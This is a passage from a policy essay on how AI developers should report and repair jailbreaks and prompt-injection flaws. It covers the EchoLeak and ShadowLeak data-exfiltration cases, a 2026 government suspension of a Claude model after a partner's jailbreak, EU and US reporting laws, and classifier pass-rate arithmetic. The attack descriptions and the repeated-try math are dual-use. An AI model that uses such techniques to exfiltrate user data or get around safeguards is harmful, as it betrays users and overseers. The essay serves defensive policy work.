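| Confirmation | Little | Decides which actions need approval | Can require staff to leave it on |
| Permissions | Little | Sets what the product can do at all | Chooses which accounts and files to connect |
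| CaMeL-style design | Little | Rebuilds the agent | Little |

With EchoLeak, a duty on the model developer to repair the flaw would have fallen on OpenAI, whose GPT-4 powered Copilot. OpenAI could have trained the model to resist better, but only Microsoft could change how Copilot displayed answers and so block the route by which data leaked. A duty on the deployers would have been worse. Ravia knows of no setting or change in behaviour that would have let them prevent the attack, short of not using Copilot.

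That seems to support putting the whole duty on the application vendor, which would fit Cohen and Fogel's view that injections belong to the system around the model. But the vendor can't secure a hospital's video cables, stop customers from giving an agent access to all their files, or retrain a model it licenses. The model developer's share of the duty is easy to overlook because each attack appears in someone else's product. If a model often obeys planted text, every product built on it has the same weakness, and only the developer can reduce it in all of them at once.

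Deployers may be unable to see an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which a planted email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from a user's mailbox to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring by the user's employer might never have detected it. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. A duty to report injections would miss such cases if it applied only to deployers.

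A workable duty would probably require whoever learns of an injection to repair the part of the system it runs and pass the report to the companies that run the other parts. For EchoLeak, Microsoft would have closed the exit and sent OpenAI the text that fooled the model. Closing an exit could count as remediation, since device rules also accept a compensating control if it reduces the risk enough. But after ReLeak, it would be reasonable to ask a vendor to search for other exits before it declares the risk acceptable.

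## Withdrawing a model: the Claude Fable 5 suspension of 2026

Most repairs to an AI system happen while people continue to use it. If a flaw seems too dangerous for that, the remaining option is to withdraw the system until someone has dealt with the flaw. A US government order led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

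### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations, which would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and that nobody had objected.

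Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. According to Moussouris's account of their report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, they used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

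According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the finder of a jailbreak tell the government at any time, so doing so was not necessarily bad practice. But the government had no standing process for reproducing an attack and judging its severity, and CNAS blames that gap for much of what followed.

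Friday 12 June went roughly like this, in US Eastern Time:

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, by one official's account.
- At 1 p.m., by the account of a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it did not describe.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls.
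- By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order's central sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before sending either model to any other country or giving any "foreign person" access to it anywhere. US export rules also treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026) reported that night that Anthropic's less capable models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

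Taken literally, the order did not require Anthropic to repair or recall Fable 5. Americans could have kept using the model with the jailbreak unfixed if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American.

### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's version on X. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A source in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described Anthropic's initial position as "no, we're not going to do anything". Another source, in the earlier Axios story, said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

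Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that the government had told Anthropic to expect this release to be the first test of the June executive order on AI security. Anthropic had also spent two months publicly warning about Mythos's hacking abilities. For both reasons, an official could reasonably have expected Anthropic to treat any bypass as urgent.

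A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

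Both accounts of the phone calls may be honest. A company can argue that a finding is trivial without refusing to act on it, and an official who believes there is an emergency may hear that argument as a refusal.

Anthropic has the better evidence about the jailbreak itself. It named the models that reproduced the results, and Moussouris, who read the report, agreed that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had opened the full cyber abilities of the underlying model, but gives no evidence beyond the officials' word. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government did not even publish the order. The government may have known more than it said. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though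 Semafor could not establish why they thought so. If they were right, that would help explain the government's hurry.

Officials also complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic did know, and said so at launch, but every other language model can also be jailbroken, and the FDA accepts a similar risk in medical devices.

Anthropic's argument about halting the industry depends on what the standard was. If any narrow jailbreak is enough to remove a model, no leading model could stay on sale. But if the developer must also have failed to act on the jailbreak, other companies could meet the standard by responding and starting work. An official also told Axios that weaker models did not pose the same threat, so the standard would have covered only models at or above the level of Mythos. Even so, it affected a second company later that month, when OpenAI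 delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The jailbreak can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic had chosen its users. Concern about foreign access explains it better. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. (Anthropic cut the firm off when asked, according to a source close to it.)

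The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether national security or hostility to Anthropic had motivated the order.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can supply, but eventually accepted much less.

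Mythos 5 returned first. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore it to what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, its users were few and the government knew who they were. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July, almost 19 days after it went offline.

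The technical remedy was the classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the safeguards were already very good when the government shut the model down.

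Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because defenders need a model to answer requests to repair code. The classifier shows that a developer can block most such attempts, but the extra false positives that followed hinder defenders, much as she had predicted.

The repair may not have hindered attackers much. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's results, which may well be able to do what the classifier just prevented. The main gain was probably political, since the government could point to a specific, testable change.

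In the rest of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also began work with other companies on what became its severity scale. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

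### The same facts under the device procedure

Under the FDA's guidance, Anthropic would have been the first to rate the jailbreak's risk. The technique was fairly easy to use, although turning the model's answers into scripts took manual work. Severity is harder to rate, because the FDA counts only injury to patients and, read literally, its guidance would put the harm at zero. Even on a scale that counted injury to anyone, a few known, minor vulnerabilities would rank low. Anthropic would almost certainly have called the risk controlled and blocked the technique in a routine update, without reporting it to the regulator or interrupting service.

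Now suppose that officials were right and the jailbreak opened the model's full hacking abilities. An attacker might then use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and the risk would be uncontrolled. Anthropic heard from Amazon between 9 and 11 June, so the FDA's time limits would have ended around 10 July and 9 August:

| | Device procedure for an uncontrolled risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
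| First judge of the risk | The manufacturer | The government |
| Notice to users, with interim protection | Within 30 days, by about 10 July | No comparable period; the government wanted both models down in 90 minutes |
| Repair | Within 60 days, by about 9 August | Classifier ready by 30 June |
| Forced withdrawal | If the maker fails to act and the FDA finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Export order the same day, without details of the concern |

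Anthropic had its repair ready almost six weeks before the device deadline. But it might have worked more slowly if its best model had still been earning money, so its speed doesn't prove that a 60-day limit would have been enough to hurry it.

The binding rule, part 806, would also have required a written report within 10 working days of the start of the correction. eCFR's *§ 806.2 Definitions* defines "correction" broadly enough to include inspecting a device and monitoring patients, so by analogy the term might include searching accounts for signs that somebody had used the jailbreak. The report would have set out what Amazon found and what Anthropic was doing about it, so officials and the company would at least have had the same document to argue about.

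The FDA also rarely orders a recall, and even with the Symbiq pump it only encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps. The Commerce Department had no recall law to apply to Fable 5, so it used export law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that this put the order on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed those powers for systems that people reach over the internet. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the order and that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress they did not have to. Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

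The device procedure's time limits are too long for a serious jailbreak, which can spread in an afternoon. If a hostile state was already using this one, even a week would have been a long wait.

The procedure also assumes that the manufacturer knows the most about the risk. Anthropic knew what its model could do, but intelligence agencies may have known more about who was attacking it. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone, and also a reason to show the developer the evidence, in confidence if necessary. Anthropic says officials did not show it the evidence.

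Withdrawing a model also achieves less than recalling a faulty pump, because attackers can switch to another model. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model that same week to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration.

Suspending a model is easier to reverse than recalling a medical device, which favours the government. Removing an implant requires surgery, whereas Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off in an evening and back on in a day. It therefore seems fair to require less evidence for a pause of two or three days than for a device recall. The order had no end date, but officials could have limited it to those few days, used them to reproduce the attack on Fable 5 and on rival models, as CNAS recommends, and then decided whether to continue.

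Finally, the device rules reward openness by letting a manufacturer that shares information about threats avoid a reporting duty in some cases. In June, a partner's report of a jailbreak led to the suspension of Anthropic's two best models within about a day of reaching the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Companies may also become less willing to let business partners test their models.

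### Rollback, fallback and restriction

Developers have several milder ways to withdraw a model than switching it off for everyone. One is a rollback, which replaces the current version with the previous one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and began the rollback on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours, and ChatGPT remained available throughout.

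This was quick because the update had introduced the fault, so the previous version did not have it. Jailbreaks are usually different because older models tend to be easier to break, as 0DIN's tests suggest. Rolling back to escape one jailbreak could therefore leave users with a model that is vulnerable to dozens of others.

Falling back to an older model can still make sense if that model is much less capable, because an attacker who jailbreaks it gains less. Fable 5 already falls back to an older model for blocked requests, and during the suspension customers had to do so for every request. Fable 5's users had no warning of the suspension, so a business that depends on a hosted model would be wise to test its product on a second one in advance.

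The developer can also restrict who uses the model, as happened with Mythos 5 on 26 June, but this requires a working system for checking identities. If Anthropic had already had one for Fable 5, it could have kept serving Americans from the first evening. Nationality is a poor predictor of misuse, but the same system could have let hospitals and known security firms keep using the model while the company worked on the classifier.

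A company can restrict what a product does, as Waymo did with its driverless taxis. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept giving rides on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). An AI developer could similarly switch off one kind of work. Anthropic might have sent all security-related coding to Opus 4.8 for three weeks and left Fable 5 available for everything else, but an export order on the whole model ruled that out.

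Waymo also issued two software recalls that month, and one of them had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). So a car company can formally acknowledge a defect before it knows how to repair it. AI developers would benefit from a similar arrangement, because if admitting to a serious jailbreak meant repairing it immediately or losing the product, they would have a strong reason to insist that it was minor.

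### Who pays when a model disappears

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5, a commercial product, to hundreds of millions of people. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using it when it was suspended. It had been on the market for only three days, so probably few of them had come to depend on it. The same order against a model in use for a year would have done far more damage.

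The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more for safety. Around 200 organisations had access to Mythos models early that month through Anthropic's programme for defenders, according to Wingrove and Metz. For two weeks or longer, they could not use Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities in their own software, while attackers kept whatever tools they had. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. A government would have to weigh the attacks that withdrawal prevents against the repairs it delays, as with the recall of an essential device.

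Allies had a further complaint. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) points to a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the order, under which no company may be able to switch off an AI system on which US national security depends. Washington then made Anthropic cut off friendly governments, some of which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Governments that agree may prefer models they can run themselves, which are the hardest to recall.

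### Weights that nobody can call back

All these forms of withdrawal depend on the developer controlling the computers on which the model runs, which it no longer does once it has published the model's weights. An essay in Lawfare says such a release has "an element of irreversibility", because policymakers may have no way to fix problems afterwards.

The developer can still remove the files from download sites, publish a warning and release a safer version. Companies that run the model for their own customers can install the new version or put a classifier in front of the old one, and many will, to protect their reputations. These measures could keep ordinary users fairly safe, particularly from prompt injection, where the user wants the repair.

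A recall warning does little about jailbreaks in an open-weight model. The owner of a faulty insulin pump has good reason to return it, but an attacker wants the model because of its flaw, so he can ignore the warning and keep his copy. He can also remove the safeguards himself, without using a jailbreak.

Duties for open-weight models therefore have to apply mainly before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, has called for developers to prove their models safe before releasing them, as drug companies must. The Lawfare essay presents this as a sign that officials were close to overreaching. Requiring such proof would be excessive for most models. A narrower rule could require developers to measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and to withhold the weights if those capabilities are dangerous enough.

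Such a rule would bind only developers within its reach. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon and wrote the same demonstration. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights, and Lutnick had no way to suspend the model.

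## Legal deadlines for reporting and repair, and whether they can be met

When officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, no American statute specified how long a developer should get. A few laws do set deadlines for reporting or repairing flaws, mainly the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Their drafters mostly had other dangers in mind, so it takes a close reading to tell whether a jailbreak or a prompt injection triggers any of these deadlines.

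### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. These include baby monitors, browsers and operating systems. The Act excludes medical devices because they have their own European rules.

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must report to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team:

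1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours.
2. It sends a notification within 72 hours, describing the general nature of the flaw and what the company and its users can do about it.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days after a fix or another mitigation becomes available.

A "severe incident", such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the company's update channel, has the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it is slow, the national team may inform them itself.

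These duties began on 11 September 2026, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that they extend to products already on the market. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the exploitation, so the company can't delay the report by delaying the repair. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says that a customer complaint or a media report can start the period. Under the American rule for medical devices, by contrast, the period starts only when the manufacturer begins a correction.

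Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risk, and supply security updates free of charge. They must do this for as long as they expect people to use the product, normally at least five years. The EU did not set a number of days for a repair, and neither did the US Congress in its law on medical devices.

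Whether the Act covers a hosted model depends on how the user reaches it. A product includes any remote processing that its manufacturer designs and that the product needs for one of its functions. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises European Commission guidance that an app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application used only through a browser generally isn't. The Act would therefore cover a chatbot's phone app and the model behind it, but not the same model used in a browser. Browser extensions count as installed software, so the Act probably covers assistants such as Claude for Chrome.

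The law is less clear when a startup's app relies on another company's hosted model. The Act excludes cloud services that someone else develops outside the manufacturer's responsibility. It may therefore bind the startup but not the model's developer, even though only the developer can retrain the model. The guidance on these questions is not binding, but regulators will probably follow it.

A flaw that has harmed nobody will rarely trigger the reporting deadline. The Act requires a report only when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" the vulnerability, and its preamble exempts flaws found in good-faith testing. Researchers found EchoLeak and ReLeak, and neither had known victims, so neither would need to be reported.

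Jailbreaks are also harder to fit under the Act, which defines security incidents by their effect on a product's data and functions. A prompt injection that steals a bank statement clearly meets that definition, but a jailbreak that produces a recipe for a poison leaves the chatbot's data and functions intact. The drafters were plainly thinking of break-ins, though a lawyer could still argue that the jailbreaker met part of the Act's test by exploiting a weakness without the system owner's permission.

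The duty to repair is wider, because it doesn't depend on an actual attack. From December 2027, a vendor that learns of an injection flaw from a researcher will have to deal with it without delay.

The requirement that products go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" could cause more trouble. Whether it applies to a product depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The Act defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. Read strictly, this could keep every email agent off the market, because their makers all know that planted text can sometimes steer the model. Regulators could avoid that result by accepting that an injection is not practically exploitable if the agent's permissions leave an attacker nothing to gain, and they have about a year to decide.

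The Act also has a sensible rule for products with several makers. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component, fix it in its own product and share any code it has written for the fix. This is close to the division of work that EchoLeak called for, if a hosted model counts as a component.

### The AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Both sets of rules apply to hosted models.

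Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to test them against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets specific deadlines for the first report: two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

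Under the Act's definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, an incident is serious only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that nobody has misused therefore doesn't qualify. The word "indirectly" could cover a poisoning committed with a jailbroken model's help, if the police discovered the model's role.

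The duty to reduce systemic risk applies even when no incident has occurred. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions would be good evidence that a developer had not done enough, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on such evidence. It can evaluate a model, ask the developer for mitigations, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are the closest equivalent in current AI law to the FDA's recall power, and they have the statutory basis that Anthropic found missing in the June order.

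The Commission has not yet used the power. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. They would concern AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. If the Act's reach is uncertain even when outsiders have suffered a break-in, a developer would probably contest its use against a jailbreak that has harmed nobody.

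The rules for high-risk systems fit prompt injection much better. Such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is such a third party, whereas a jailbreaker is usually an authorised user. A provider with reason to think its system falls short of this requirement must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if no one has been harmed.

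If harm follows, Article 73, *Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), allows at most 15 days to report it, and less in the most serious cases. The authority that receives the report then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July, postponed the high-risk rules, so recruiters will have to wait for the protection those rules offer. The rules for systems in listed uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The rules for AI inside products already covered by other safety laws will follow in August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses.

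### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of how they offer the model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police.

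The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out almost all jailbreaks and injections. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries that follow from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model. An incident without an injury qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

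SB 53 sets no deadline for repairs, but it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that promised in its framework to block serious jailbreaks within a week could therefore face a penalty for taking a month, while one that made no such promise would not. Device law has a similar weakness, because whether a fix counts as a recall depends on what the maker claimed.

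New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Amendments brought its definitions close to California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had also treated critical failures of technical controls as reportable if they demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions might have met that test.

| Law | Time to report | Time to repair | Hosted models | A flaw with no harm yet |
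|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | "Without delay", from December 2027 | Yes through an installed app; generally no through a browser | No report; repair of most injections |
| AI Act, most capable models | "Without undue delay" | No set period | Yes | No report; perhaps a duty to mitigate |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | At most 15 days, from December 2027 | "Immediately", from December 2027 | Yes | No report; correction of many injections |
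| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None | Yes | Almost never |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 2027 | None | Yes | Almost never |

If all of these laws had applied in June 2026, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have required a report under any of them, unless Anthropic had obtained reliable evidence for the officials' suspicion that a group linked to China was using it.

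Requiring reports within a few days, but only for confirmed jailbreaks above a set severity, seems a reasonable compromise. Requiring them only after recognised harm would miss many jailbreaks, while requiring them for every flaw would overwhelm regulators.

### Five steps in a repair

Words like "without delay" hide a practical difficulty, because repairing an AI system is several jobs that take very different amounts of time.

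| Step | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Reply, then repeat the attack | The same | Hours to days |
| Limit the harm | Widen the safety margin, ban accounts, send risky subjects to a weaker model | Require approval for actions, disconnect tools | Hours to days |
| Block the reported technique | Retrain a classifier | Close the route by which data leaves | Days to months |
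| Block its variants | Attack the new defence and retrain | Look for other routes | Weeks to months, then repeat |
| Remove the cause | A model that recognises harmful requests in any wording | A model that never mistakes data for an instruction | Possibly never |

A company can meet a deadline of a day or two for acknowledging a report, because this requires little more than someone on duty. Reproducing the attack may take longer if the report omits the model's version or settings.

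A company can also limit the harm quickly if it has prepared for it, as OpenAI showed when it rolled back GPT-4o in one day. Anthropic can adjust the size of its safety margin. A developer with no fallback model, no way to identify its users and no way to switch off individual tools would have to either leave the flaw open or shut everything down.

Anthropic promises immediate mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks only "upon confirmation of severity". That condition is prudent in a company's own policy, but in a law it would let a slow assessment delay every later step. Legal deadlines should therefore run from the date of a credible report.

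Blocking the reported technique takes longer, though few repair times are public. Anthropic had its new Fable 5 classifier ready about three weeks after Amazon's report. OpenAI took between five and nine weeks to block ShadowLeak, an attack that stole email through OpenAI's research agent. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about five to fix a similar flaw in 2024. Doctronic's chatbot was reportedly still vulnerable two months after the test that exposed the problem.

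Microsoft began repairing EchoLeak by April, up to three months after hearing of it, and finished in May. Its slower times therefore don't prove that the repair work takes four months. A deadline might have shortened the wait before the work began more than it would have shortened the work.

These cases are also a biased sample. They became public mostly because somebody had finished a repair, so jailbreaks that a developer ignored are missing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers who receive reports from FAR.AI set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. They think published repair times could be a basis for mandatory deadlines. Until such figures exist, any repair deadline set by law will be partly a guess.

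The work of blocking attack variants has no clear end, as Microsoft's repeated repairs of Copilot show. A developer can confirm that a few hundred rewordings of a jailbreak now fail, but an attacker may try another. A deadline for this work is still reasonable, provided the law specifies how much testing is enough.

Nobody yet knows how to remove the underlying cause of jailbreaks and prompt injection, so the law can't set a deadline for doing it, and requiring it within 60 days would effectively ban language models.

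### Why "fixed" needs a number

A repaired AI system usually still fails, but less often. Even the classifier that ended the Fable 5 suspension, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, could let it through in up to 1%.

An attacker who can try repeatedly turns that small rate into a large one. If 1% of attempts pass and the attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 0.99. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

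1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The same formula gives the following chances of at least one success:

| Attempts that pass | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 36% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The top row uses a real figure from Anthropic, which reports that its first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That was a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, an attacker would have a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries.

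Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If a classifier detects a certain prompt once, it will probably detect it the next hundred times too, so repeating the prompt achieves less than the formula predicts. An attacker who changes the prompt after each failure may do better than predicted. The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Anthropic says the few answers that still get past its classifier are too vague to help an attacker. If so, the harmful success rate is well below 1%.

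A regulator can start with an acceptable risk and calculate the pass rate needed to meet it. To limit an attacker with 100 independent tries to a 5% chance of success, the developer has to reduce the pass rate to about 0.05%, or one attempt in 2,000. The developer can also limit the number of tries. If it bans accounts after ten blocked attempts, an attacker facing a 1% pass rate has about a 10% chance of success, roughly the same as with 100 tries at a 0.1% pass rate. In this example, good monitoring reduces the risk about as much as a classifier that lets through a tenth as many attempts, until the attacker opens more accounts.

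A developer can fairly easily test whether a repair keeps the success rate of attacks low. If 0.1% of attacks succeeded, 3,000 in a row would fail only about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A developer whose repair blocks 3,000 automated attacks can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of that kind will succeed. This result doesn't apply to kinds of attack that the testing tool never tried.

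A pass rate alone would also be easy to game, since a chatbot that refuses every request lets no attacks through. In an invented example, a service gets ten million harmless requests a day. Its current filter lets 1% of attacks through and blocks 5,000 of the harmless requests, while a stricter one lets 0.1% through and blocks 50,000. The stricter filter lowers the chance that at least one of 100 attacks gets through from 63% to 10%, but it blocks another 45,000 harmless requests a day.

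Blocking some harmless requests is probably worth it to stop a model from helping with nerve agents, but it would be absurd for a homework tutor that sometimes gives away the answer. A definition of "fixed" therefore needs to state how often attacks succeed, how many tries it assumes an attacker makes and how many harmless requests the filter blocks, with different limits for different harms.

### Three designs for a deadline

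A prompt injection flaw in an email agent shows how the possible rules would differ. On 1 March, a researcher tells the vendor that hidden text in a message makes the agent forward the user's bank statement in one try out of five.

A law could set a fixed date, such as 30 April, by which the vendor must eliminate the flaw. This rule is easy to understand and enforce, and it works for a broken password check. But a vendor can't guarantee that its model will never follow planted instructions. To meet the deadline, it can withdraw the agent, or it can define the flaw as one particular message, block that message and declare the problem solved. Honest vendors would be at a disadvantage because they would have to admit that the cause remained.

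Under a **graded deadline for reducing risk**, each step has its own date. The vendor might have to acknowledge the report by 3 March, make the agent ask for approval before every outgoing message by 5 March, and block the reported technique by the end of March. By the end of April, the success rate of outside testers using variants of the attack would have to be below a set limit, and the vendor would publish that rate along with the number of harmless emails it blocks. The vendor would have no deadline for removing the cause, but would regularly explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

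These dates are only illustrations. A public jailbreak that helps with weapons would need interim limits within hours, while a mild flaw could wait for the next regular update. The FDA's 30- and 60-day conditions have a similar structure. A vendor could get more time by rating its own flaw as mild, so an independent party would need the power to change the rating.

The law could set a **minimum attack cost** instead of addressing individual flaws. For example, it could require that a competent tester be unable to make the agent leak data with less than $10,000 of work. The researcher's report would matter because it showed that the actual cost was far lower. The vendor could choose how to raise the cost, such as by retraining the agent, narrowing its permissions or rebuilding it. That freedom is valuable because the best remedy for an injection is often a design change that no list of patches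 would include.

The cost of breaking a model depends heavily on who tests it. FAR.AI's automated tool did not break OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Developers can use a minimum cost to decide how strong safeguards should be before release, but a legal deadline is still needed for when a working attack has leaked.

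Of the three, the graded deadline seems best for flaws that someone has reported. A minimum cost would also be useful for the few subjects, such as weapons, where even one successful attack could be disastrous. Fixed dates make sense for the steps a company fully controls, which are acknowledging a report, warning the people who can protect themselves and setting interim limits.

### Objections to a deadline

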